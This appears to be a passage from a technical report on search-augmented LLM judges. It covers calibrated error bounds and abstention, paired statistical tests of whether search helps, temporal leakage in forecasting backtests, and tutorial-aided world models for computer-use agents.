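Suppose that on these cases, one pair of limits lets through 200 verdicts, of which 28 are wrong. The observed error rate is 14%, but that may be partly luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for luck. It is the highest true error rate at which a result this good, 28 errors or fewer in 200, would still occur 5% of the time. For $w$ errors among $m$ accepted verdicts, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution:

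$$R^{\text{upper}} = \text{BetaInv}(0.95;\; w+1,\; m-w)$$

Here the bound is 18.7%, so this pair of limits meets the 20% target. It would still meet it with up to 30 errors. The bound also depends on the number of cases, so 7 errors in 50, which is also 14%, gives a bound of about 25%.

Badshah and colleagues set both limits together. They run the judge with and without search on every labelled case, try every pair of limits, and choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the error bound within the target. Suppose the example has 400 labelled cases and 200 accepted verdicts. The judge might have given 60 of these without searching, with 6 errors, and 140 after searching, with 22 errors. Raising $t_2$ might add 40 verdicts with 14 errors. The total would then be 42 errors in 240 verdicts, and the bound of about 22% would exceed the target, so the system keeps the stricter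 limit and a coverage of 50%.

Trying so many pairs weakens the guarantee. The calculation is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but when the best of a million pairs is chosen, its low error rate may be partly luck. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, this raises the bound for 28 errors in 200 from 18.7% to about 30%. When Badshah and colleagues applied the correction to NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, coverage at a 20% target fell from 82% to 5%.

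The correction is much too strict because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. In the tests, error rates stayed within the target without it. But the paper's main coverage figures omit the correction, so they lack the full guarantee. A developer who wants a valid bound without losing so much coverage could choose the limits on half of the labelled cases and calculate the bound on the other half.

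Even a valid bound on the error rate applies only to the average across all accepted verdicts. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the commands that language models send to other software, shows that the error rate in a rare category can be far above the overall target. If a judge meets a 5% target and a tenth of its accepted verdicts concern evictions, up to half of the eviction verdicts could be wrong.

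### How much searching adds to coverage

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four sets, using half to set the limits and half to measure the results. The table shows the tests in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, both wrote and judged the factual answers.

| Question set | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Coverage at 20% target, no search | Coverage at 20% target, search when unsure | Cases where search raised uncertainty |
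|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 20% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 14% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 29% |

On NQ-Open, searching raised accuracy by 25 points and coverage by 75. Coverage rose more because 79% of all verdicts were right with search, already close to the target of less than 20% error. The judge had to drop only some of the doubtful verdicts to get safely below that limit.

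At a 5% error target, the same searching judge covered 12% of TriviaQA and almost none of the other sets. The best of the 32 combinations of models and question sets reached 21%. A better measure of uncertainty can help, though not on every set. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict whether each verdict was right, coverage at the 5% target rose from 0 to 71% on PopQA but was 2% or less on the other three sets. For advice about evictions or medicines, even one wrong verdict in 20 may be too many, so a judge like this would give no verdict on most cases.

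When the judge gives no verdict, a person or another system has to handle the case. Lee and colleagues suggest that an event forecaster could fall back on the prediction-market price. The man booking flights could similarly fall back on the single ticket, but the tenant has no obvious fallback.

Badshah and colleagues also ran the prompt for search results with no results in it. Coverage on HotpotQA rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. On these figures, most of the gain came from the change of prompt, although the researchers credit the retrieved evidence. They report no such check for NQ-Open, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 7% to 82% there is due to searching.

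Searching made the judge less sure in 14 to 29% of cases, most often when the results were only partly relevant or disagreed with each other. This is appropriate if the judge was confidently wrong, but if it was right, it may now abstain on a case it could have decided. The most confident verdicts avoid this problem because the system doesn't search when the judge's unaided uncertainty is below the limit.

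Searching only when the judge is uncertain also leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. One unaided judge accepted the answer that Chad's flag is plain green, and changed its verdict only after search results identified that flag as Libya's former one. With a loose enough limit on uncertainty, it would never have searched. In advice, outdated knowledge such as last year's rent rules is a likely cause of such mistakes. It is probably best to search every time the answer depends on something that changes, and otherwise only when the judge is uncertain.

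More searching won't prevent every abstention. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system on small collections where the evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, though the prompt already contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

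### When the search results change

Limits set using one day's search results may not suit another day's. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later and found that many of the pages returned were different. The average overlap between the old and new top three pages was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, where 1 means all three pages match and 0.5 means two do.

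The error rate stayed within every target with the old limits still in place. For HotpotQA at the 20% target, the error rate was 18% both times, while coverage fell from 74% to 72%.

That is encouraging about search engines, but trivia is an easy case because the actor who voiced a cartoon character is the same three months later, and many pages name him. An outcome judge has to deal with facts that change, such as the length of the passport queue, so limits set in September may not hold in the week before Christmas.

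### Does the guarantee carry over to outcomes?

The proof assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong, and that labelled and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Predictions about advice fit none of these assumptions well. Most of the objections below follow from the mathematics, not from experiments on advice.

Even defining a wrong verdict about an outcome is hard. The searching judge rejected the 75-minute connection because of a 30% risk of missing the second flight. If the traveler books it anyway, he will probably catch that flight, but this would not make the verdict a mistake. If a rejection counted as wrong whenever the traveler would have made the connection, a perfect judge would be wrong in about 70% of such cases and could meet a 20% target error rate only by abstaining. Developers could limit a different loss, such as the Brier score, but even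 a perfect forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21.

An outcome judge should search when new evidence could plausibly move its estimate across the break-even point. The uncertainty formula is also a poor guide to this, because it is highest at a probability of 50%, while the flight advice breaks even at a risk of 20%. Under the formula, a judge with good evidence for a 50% risk would search again, although the advice scores −180 and another page is unlikely to bring the estimate below 20%. A judge that guesses 20% would have lower uncertainty, even though a single page could change its verdict.

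Outcomes take time to become known, and bad ones may take the longest. Suppose a judge approves withholding rent for 100 tenants. Seventy landlords repair the boiler within two weeks, and the other 30 start eviction proceedings after three months. A developer who counts the settled cases after one month finds 70 successes and no failures, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 30%. Waiting at least three months for every case would remove this bias, but the limits would rest on older cases. And if tenants drop a plan because the judge rejects it, nobody learns what it would have led to.

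Outcomes are often not independent either. One snowstorm at the hub could make 50 travelers miss their connections on the same evening. If a developer treats them as 50 independent cases, the bound will look far more precise than it is.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that when cases change over time, the expected error rate can exceed the target by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which measures their difference on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 20% target and a distance of 0.15, the expected error rate could reach 35%. Resetting the limits on fresh labelled cases removes the excess.

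Experiments on other language tasks suggest that this problem arises in practice. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a related method with fixed limits missed its target in 15 of 25 set-ups when the cases drifted over time, while a version that kept adjusting its limits missed in only one. But adjusting the limits requires quick feedback, which an outcome judge rarely gets. When the limits came from one dataset and the cases from another, both versions missed the target in 14 of 16 runs.

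Safer methods may meet their targets by refusing to answer. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested 16 sequences of medical and maths questions in deliberately difficult orders. A fixed limit missed its target in 14 of them. A method designed to stay valid throughout a sequence never missed its target, but it answered no questions in 9 of the 16 sequences.

Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged requires new calibration. This is a particular problem when a developer uses the judge to train a proposing model, because the model changes with every update. Training also pushes the model towards advice that the judge accepts, including advice it accepts by mistake. The developer would need new labelled outcomes throughout training, and for advice like the tenant's, each batch would take months to arrive.

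## How to test whether searching helped

To find out whether searching helped, a developer has to run the judge on the same cases with and without search, and change nothing else. Measuring accuracy only with search isn't enough, because a model that gets 72% of its verdicts right with search might have got 72% without it.

### A fair comparison

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested event forecasting by giving eight models the same prompt and the same 287 questions in four settings: no tools, a fixed archive, screened web search, and both the archive and web search.

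The prompt has to be the same with and without search, because a fuller prompt can raise a judge's score by itself, as it did by 15 points for Findeis and colleagues. Both judges also have to make the same number of forecasts, because averaging several forecasts tends to improve accuracy even without search. If the searching judge reports the median of five forecasts and the unaided judge makes only one, some of the gain may come from the four extra forecasts.

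Comparing judges on the same cases matters most. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, analysed 12 versions of an event-forecasting system on the same 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for under 3%, so a judge given easier questions could easily beat a better one.

Two versions of a judge can be given the same cases but scored on different ones. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined a few questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each run on the questions it answered. Murphy left out one model's results because it submitted forecasts on 6% of market questions in one version and 82% in the other. Failed runs counted as 0.5 in the first version and as the model's latest estimate in the second, so the comparison partly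 measured how each version handled failed runs. A developer should score missing verdicts by the same rule in both versions and report how many there were.

Searching also adds a lot of text to the prompt, which can change a model's answer regardless of its content. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies how irrelevant context changes the way a model computes an answer that the question already determines. Badshah and colleagues got most of their judge's extra coverage on HotpotQA from a search prompt with no results in it. So the test needs a control judge that receives irrelevant text in place of the search results. This text should have the same format and length as the results and not be labeled as irrelevant.

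*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on Bangladeshi bar-exam questions, using irrelevant legal text as a control. Before any fine-tuning, the irrelevant text changed accuracy on the Bangla questions by between −2.5 and +4.0 points. Sections of law from the better of two retrieval methods raised it by 1.5 to 29.2 points, so for most of the models the gain came mainly from the content of the retrieved law.

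The control text should come from a different subject. In a second experiment, Mahadi and colleagues supplied the section of law that settled each question along with four other sections from the same act. Accuracy for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, rose from 50.7% with no law to 68.0%. When they replaced the crucial section with another from the same act, accuracy was still 58.0%. Related text can apparently help even when it doesn't contain the answer, so using it as the control would understate how much searching adds.

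### A paired test on 200 cases

Suppose an assistant advises airline passengers to claim compensation for delayed flights, and a developer has 200 old claims with a record of whether the airline paid. (The claims and all the results here are invented.) A judge predicts "paid" or "refused" for each claim, once without search and once with it:

| | Unaided judge right | Unaided judge wrong | Total |
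|---|---|---|---|
| Searching judge right | 110 | 34 | 144 |
| Searching judge wrong | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 64% (128 of 200) to 72% (144 of 200). McNemar's test uses only the 52 cases where exactly one version was right, because the other 148, where both were right or both wrong, can't show which version is better. If searching made no difference to accuracy, each version would be equally likely to be the right one in each of the 52 cases, so the split would be about 26 to 26. The test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 34 to 18.

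*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, uses this version of the formula:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}} = \frac{(|34 - 18| - 1)^2}{34 + 18} = \frac{225}{52} = 4.33$$

Here $n_{01}$ is the number of cases that only the searching judge got right, and $n_{10}$ is the number that only the unaided judge got right. A value this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on MRI scanners, uses an exact calculation instead when the two counts add up to fewer than 25. Here they add up to 52, and the exact calculation also gives 4%.

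The gain is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15 points. A developer who needed a gain of at least 5 points to justify searching couldn't yet tell whether this judge achieves it.

If the developer treated 64% and 72% as results from two separate sets of 200 claims, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8.5% of the time, and the gain would no longer be significant. The paired test is more sensitive because the hard claims are the same for both versions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between models, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test.

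Sampling each version many times makes the test even more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, on a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models has to be 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many samples. With only one sample from each version, some of the 52 disagreements are noise. The developer can estimate how many by running the unaided judge twice and counting how often its answers differ.

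If the judge gets 126 claims right in the control, where it reads irrelevant text, the gain probably comes from the content of the search results. If it gets 140 right, most of the gain comes from something else, such as the format of the prompt.

McNemar's test also assumes that the cases are independent. Mahadi and colleagues asked each of their 199 exam questions in both Bangla and English, and counted these as 199 independent items rather than 398. Claims for the same delayed flight should likewise be grouped rather than counted as independent cases.

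For a judge that gives probabilities, the developer can compare squared errors instead of right and wrong verdicts. Murphy draws cases at random from the original set thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two systems each time. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval.

### Sorting the searching judge's errors

The searching judge got 56 claims wrong. To decide what to improve, the developer needs to know where each one went wrong, which requires a saved copy of the judge's queries, the pages it read and its reasoning. For each error, an annotator first writes down the fact that should have settled the claim, such as a rule about strikes. The annotator then looks for the first stage at which the judge lost that fact:

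| Label | Errors | How the annotator assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | 22 | No page that the judge retrieved contains the fact |
| Not used | 19 | A retrieved page contains the fact, but the judge's reasoning takes no account of it |
| Misread | 15 | The judge relies on the passage but gets its meaning wrong |

Suppose a rule requires airlines to pay when their own staff strike. If the judge's search found no page with this rule, the label is "not found". If the judge retrieved the rule but predicted a refusal because "strikes are usually exempt", the label is "not used". If another page requires payment for *arriving* three hours late, and the judge applied this to a flight that left three hours late but arrived less than three hours late, the label is "misread".

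*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system for repairing failed answers, also assigns each failure to the earliest stage that made it unrecoverable. It separates searches that went in the wrong direction from good searches that failed to return the evidence. A developer could split the 22 "not found" errors the same way, because the first kind needs better queries and the second needs a better search service.

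If a test set lists the passages needed for each answer, a program can do some of the sorting. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) assigns its labels by comparing the passages a model cites with the passages it needed. But a model can cite a passage without relying on it, or rely on one without citing it. The annotator can check whether the judge relied on a passage by deleting it and running the judge again several times. If the verdicts and probabilities stay the same, the judge probably wasn't using the passage.

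For the "not found" errors, the annotator can similarly add the missing passage to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. It may often stay the same, because a judge can have the evidence and still get the answer wrong. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examined 2,758 factual answers that had been marked wrong, and the system had read every required paragraph for 1,510 of them. Some of those answers were only worded differently from the answer key, so an annotator should also check that each answer marked wrong is actually wrong.

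The counts set a limit on what each improvement could achieve. Perfect retrieval would correct at most 22 errors, raising accuracy to 83%. Perfect reading and use of the pages already retrieved would correct at most 34, raising it to 89%. Some errors fit none of these labels. Badshah and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of their own judge's mistakes came from misunderstanding the question.

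### How answers leak into tests on past cases

The developer used old claims to avoid waiting for new ones. But the judge searches today's web, which may contain what happened afterwards. For example, it might find a forum post by a passenger saying that the airline paid everyone on a certain flight. It would then be looking up the outcome instead of predicting it. This leakage is particularly harmful here because it helps only the searching judge. If the model learned the outcome in training, the judge benefits with or without search, and searching can look less useful than it is.

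Evaluators usually try to keep out later information by limiting the search to pages dated before the prediction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it still gets through. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and an old article can appear beside a newer sidebar, advert or comment. Search engines also get dates wrong. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages from January through September 2024, returned one supposedly from January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

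Later events can affect how a search engine ranks pages, even when every page was written before the cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, the results were largely about US politics, although that date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. The choice of pages can thus give the judge a hint about what will matter later, and a filter that checks each page separately can't detect this.

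The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But a model given the test date of 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the question already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions where every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For the compensation claims, that means including every claim filed in a given month and waiting until all their deadlines have passed.

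An agent may find the test itself online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers from pages that give a question's context or answer.

### An audit of date-filtered search

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common the problem is. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with date filters set to the day the question opened, and collected around 100 pages per question from each search engine.

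Another language model then graded every page from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer, and a 4 meant it gave the answer outright. The model's grades agreed fairly well with human labels on 134 pages (weighted kappa 0.85).

On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page graded 3 or higher, and 41% had a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the date filter let through a 2017 database whose owners updated it until 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a December 2023 launch. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

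Missing information can also be a clue to the outcome. For a question about a US–Iran war by 2024, one page was a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that listed no war.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had a model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 of the questions from 2025 using different sets of the pages from Google:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
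|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Strong clues or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Forecasting 0.5 on every question would score 0.25, so the leak-free pages gave the model almost no help. Leakage accounts for the improvement between the first and third rows, but someone who saw only those rows would conclude that searching had more than halved the Brier score.

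The inflation would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model read the leaky pages without the many clean ones that a search would also return. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so any page it misunderstood could have affected both steps. But given the audit, a large gain from date-filtered search is hard to trust unless the researchers also checked what the pages said.

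### Defences and what they cost

Murphy keeps live web search but adds three more layers of protection to the date filter:

1. The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
2. A second language model reads the results and removes any that contain later information.
3. Tools that fetch data, such as share prices or Wikipedia pages, return only values or versions from before the forecast date.
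4. The system blocks websites that might show the outcome, such as the prediction market that the question came from.

A different model then checked 2,272 search results and judged that 341 contained leaks, 320 of which the second layer had caught. The other 21 were 1.5% of the results the forecasting agent saw, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. No human checked these labels. In a similar audit, *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 137 of 10,000 results that had passed its filter, and human reviewers confirmed all 137.

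Murphy's filter also removed 577 clean results, about 30% of all the clean ones. A searching judge tested this way has less evidence than it would in normal use, so the test may underestimate what searching adds. Running one system five times on 400 questions also cost about \$250. Limiting data tools by date doesn't restore the original values of figures that were later revised.

A filter that is given the answer can introduce bias, because it may remove a genuine old forecast that turned out to be right. Wang and colleagues therefore had their reviewing model judge each page without showing it the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of 302,561 pages, including any whose date remained unclear.

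A frozen archive gives stronger protection because it contains only pages saved before the forecast date. Wang and colleagues built one from about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, and *FutureSim* uses a similar archive of 7.36 million news articles. Wang and colleagues rank their pages with a simple word-matching method that uses statistics from the archive alone, so later events can't influence the ranking.

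The drawback of using an archive is its limited coverage. A news archive might be enough for forecasting an election, but it probably won't contain an airline's conditions of carriage. A language model judging compensation claims would need an archive that someone had started building before the claims were settled.

Neither filters nor archives can remove what a model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable, and suggest using questions from at least a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, after the model's release. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead proposes estimating how much this kind of leakage has improved a model's score and adjusting for it.

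Live questions avoid both problems because nobody knows the answer yet, but developers have to wait for the results. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) entered three weekly rounds of FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark, and the organisers released results about two weeks after each submission. For compensation claims or evictions, the wait would be months. Developers also can't fix a fault in the judge and rerun it on the same live questions, and scores from different months aren't comparable because the questions differ.

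The most practical approach is probably to use an archive or carefully filtered search during development, then confirm the final result with a smaller live test. The searching, unaided and control versions should all make their predictions on the same day.

### Cases that the documents cannot settle

Searching can't help if the available documents contain nothing that bears on the outcome. If half the test cases are like this, even an excellent searching judge will show only a small average gain. Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, a benchmark of event forecasts, tried to identify such cases in advance. They collected prediction-market questions that were settled in January 2025, along with an average of about 560 news articles for each, and scored every article by

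$$\text{CIL}_i = P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid do(X_i = 1)) - P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid do(X_i = 0))$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is what actually happened, and $X_i$ is 1 if the event in article $i$ took place and 0 if it did not. The *do* means that the calculation sets $X_i$ to that value and leaves everything before it unchanged. For example, suppose a bill became law, and an article reports that it passed a committee vote. If the chance of it becoming law was 0.9 after passing the vote and would have been 0.1 after failing it, the article scores 0.8. A language model estimates these probabilities from the article and other news in the preceding 30 days.

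A question counts as answerable if at least one of its articles scores above 0.7. Of the questions, 612 met this threshold, and the other 43 went into a separate set. Giving models the 20 highest-scoring articles for each question improved the Brier score by 0.084 on the answerable questions but by only 0.018 on the others. A developer who tested a searching judge only on the separate set could wrongly conclude that searching did little to improve its predictions.

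These gains are much larger than a real searching judge is likely to get, because the score used to choose the articles depends on the known outcome. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's Brier score on the answerable questions got worse, from 0.243 to between 0.272 and 0.303, depending on the retrieval method and the number of articles. Agents that could search repeatedly did better than the same model without retrieval in 7 of 12 combinations of model and retrieval method. So even when useful articles exist, a judge may fail to find them or use them well.

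Tao, Bai and colleagues also take the improvement from the best articles as a sign that little leakage remained, but leaked articles would improve the scores too. An article that gave away the answer might well get a high score, so selecting questions this way could even favour those with leaks, which is why leakage checks should come first.

A safer method for the compensation claims is to have someone who doesn't know the outcomes search the permitted documents thoroughly and record whether they contain enough to support a prediction. Suppose this person finds nothing useful for 9 of the 22 claims labelled "not found". Better retrieval could then correct at most 13 errors, raising accuracy to 78.5% instead of 83%. The developer should report results separately for claims with and without enough evidence, but keep both in the test because passengers will ask about both.

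## Results on predicting what an action does

Searching is most likely to help a judge on computer tasks, because the documents it finds are often manuals that explain what each menu and button does. In one example from Mei and colleagues, a user wants a screenshot from the desktop inserted at the cursor's position in a document. An agent that relies on the model's own knowledge loses the cursor's position and gets stuck. With a tutorial, it uses the Insert Image command, which keeps the cursor in place.

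### How R-WoM chooses an action

In R-WoM, one language model both proposes actions and judges them:

1. It rewrites the task as a full question, so that "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about forking the ChatGPT repository in GitLab. It searches a collection of over 30,000 passages from WikiHow and software manuals, reranks the results and keeps the best five.
2. It looks at the current screen, but not at the tutorials, and proposes a few possible actions.
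3. For each action, it reads the tutorials and writes a rollout of several steps: what the screen would show, what it would do next, and what the screen would show after that.
4. It ranks all the rollouts in one list, again with the tutorials in its prompt.
5. The agent carries out the top-ranked action, looks at the real result and returns to step 2.

The searching judge does steps 3 and 4. Searching takes about 5 seconds of the 7 to 16 minutes that a task lasts, and almost all the time goes to writing rollouts. A faster version proposes a single action when the next move is clear, and skips the rollouts when the proposed actions are nearly the same. In tests on desktop tasks, this cut rollout use by more than 80% and lowered success by about 1.5 points.

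Tutorials also let the judge look further ahead. Success peaked with rollouts of about three steps and then declined. WebDreamer, an earlier system that predicts without tutorials, stopped improving after two steps.

### Plans marked against the tutorial

Before testing the whole system, Mei and colleagues gave three models some shorter tests without tutorials. In one, the models saw a web page and an action, and picked which of two similar pages came next. They were right 77 to 86% of the time. In another, they picked which of two sequences of pages came from a successful attempt at a task, and were right 84 to 87% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

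The three models did worse when they had to write a plan for a whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three, judged whether each plan, including its own, matched a tutorial passage that a person had chosen for the task. Depending on the model, only 50 to 65% of the plans matched, and using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge changed no model's result by more than 5 points. When the models could read retrieved tutorials before planning, 85 to 95% of their plans matched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, going from 26 matching plans to 38, though there were only 40 tasks.

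Much of that rise probably comes from reading the answer, since the search found the passage used as the answer key over 85% of the time on desktop tasks and over 90% of the time on websites. The model that compared plans with the tutorial checked whether they used its exact labels, positions, order and methods. It accepted extra steps but rejected any that departed from the tutorial, so a plan that used a keyboard shortcut instead of a menu could fail this check even if it worked.

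The test shows that the models can follow instructions they have found, which a judge also needs to do, but it doesn't show that they predict consequences better. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the next-page and successful-attempt tests with tutorials, but they report those results only without tutorials.

### Gains on whole tasks

Running the agents is a better test, because a program checks whether they completed the task. Mei and colleagues ran them on about 85 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 113 website tasks from WebArena, all of which had suitable tutorials. The table gives success rates on the desktop tasks, with WebDreamer as the unaided judge.

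| Computer tasks (OSWorld) | No judge | No judge, proposing model reads tutorials | Unaided judge | Searching judge (R-WoM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |

The searching judge beat the unaided one by 2.5 to 9.1 points on desktop tasks and by 2.7 to 4.0 points on websites. The 23.4% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 31.2% to 38.5%. Newer models also benefited, with success on the desktop tasks rising from 62.1% to 67.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

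However, the two judges differ in more than their access to tutorials. WebDreamer scores each rollout separately as a failure, on track or a success, while R-WoM ranks the rollouts against each other. When Mei and colleagues had R-WoM score rollouts separately, the way WebDreamer does, it lost 2.4 to 2.9 points. Its lead over WebDreamer was then about 7 points for Qwen and 5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only half a point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So ranking may explain nearly all of the gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about a third of it for the other two.

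Irrelevant tutorials did not visibly hurt performance in these tests. The search failed on 16 or 17 of the website tasks, depending on the model, and on 4 or 5 of the desktop tasks. On each of these tasks, R-WoM and WebDreamer either both succeeded or both failed. Mei and colleagues suspect this is because the model is prompted to use a tutorial only if it fits the current screen.

The other 276 desktop tasks had no suitable tutorials, so a model wrote about 1,300 general ones from recordings of agents doing different tasks. R-WoM again did better, scoring 2.9 to 4.9 points higher than WebDreamer. But in these results, all four methods score exactly 3.57 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That would be a strange coincidence in separate runs, so the figures need independent confirmation.

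The main experiments also lack a comparison with a judge that reads the tutorials but writes no rollouts. Without it, readers can't tell whether the tutorials improved the predictions or the judge simply learned from them which action to pick.

### What the tutorial adds for the judge

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, made that comparison. They paired each of 360 OSWorld tasks with a single tutorial for it and tested three Qwen models. In each test, the same model proposed three actions and then ranked them as the judge. The judge was prompted to compare the actions' expected results but didn't have to write rollouts.

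The next experiment varied who could read the tutorial. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed within 15 steps and within 50, averaged over three runs.

| Who reads the tutorial (computer tasks) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29.9 / 32.5 | 43.8 / 47.4 | 56.8 / 65.1 |
| Judge only | 32.4 / 39.5 | 45.2 / 47.9 | 60.1 / 67.1 |
| Proposing model only | 40.5 / 45.7 | 50.2 / 55.4 | 61.3 / 70.9 |
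| Both | 42.2 / 46.8 | 51.7 / 57.4 | 61.7 / 71.0 |

Giving the tutorial to the judge alone raised success by 0.5 to 7.0 points, while giving it to the proposing model alone raised success by 4.5 to 13.2 points. Once the proposing model had the tutorial, giving it to the judge as well added only 0.1 to 2.0 points. This added gain was positive in all six comparisons, so it may be real, but each difference is small enough to be noise, since repeated runs of the same set-up often differed by a point or two.

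One likely reason is that a judge can only choose among the actions it receives. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to give up. Nguyen and colleagues examined more than 30 rollouts from their own version of R-WoM and found tasks that the tutorial marked as infeasible. The proposing model didn't have the tutorial and kept generating actions to attempt these tasks, so the judge had no good action to choose.

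The judge's tutorial also contains only material that the proposing model has already read. The same overlap can occur with advice, because chatbots can often search the web. If the chatbot that told the tenant to withhold rent had already read the city's housing rules, a judge that reads the same rules may add little. It would probably add more by looking for different evidence, such as reports of tenants whose landlords evicted them.

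In one respect, the experiment understates what a judge of advice could do. The agent always carries out the top-ranked action, whereas a judge that gives absolute scores can reject every option.

The two studies agree more than the title of the newer one suggests. In R-WoM the proposing model never sees the tutorials, so its gains of 2.5 to 9.1 points over an unaided judge should be compared with the other study's "judge only" gains of 0.5 to 7.0 points. The studies disagree about how much tutorials help a proposing model that works without a judge. On desktop tasks, Mei and colleagues found changes between −0.7 and +4.5 points, while Nguyen and colleagues found gains of 2.5 to 11.6. The quality of the tutorials may explain the difference, since Mei and colleagues used the five best passages from a collection of manuals and Nguyen and colleagues used one tutorial matched to each task.

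Tutorials helped more with specialised programs, which the models probably knew less about. On 169 tasks in scientific software, giving the tutorial to both the proposing model and the judge raised success from 18.3% to 40.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 30.4% to 48.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. Nguyen and colleagues didn't separate the judge's share of these gains.

### A judge that sees the real future

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether rollouts help a judge that already has a tutorial. With R-WoM's written rollouts, success ranged from 7.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher than with no rollouts. The smallest model did worst, losing between 3.6 and 7.5 points. Some of the rollouts that Nguyen and colleagues examined described screens wrongly or left out important details, which can mislead the judge. The paper doesn't break these errors down by model.

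To test whether better predictions might still help, the researchers replaced the predictions with real outcomes. At every step, they copied the virtual computer for each proposed action, carried out the action on that copy, and continued for up to three steps. The judge saw real screenshots of the results before choosing an action. The screenshots matched what later happened on the main computer more than 99% of the time.

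Even so, adding the screenshots to the tutorial changed success on the OSWorld tasks by between −3.7 and +2.1 points, and no improvement was statistically significant. The screenshots were more useful without a tutorial. With Qwen3-VL-32B, seeing two steps ahead raised success by 4.2 points with a 15-step limit and by 3.2 points with a 50-step limit, while seeing one step ahead made almost no difference.

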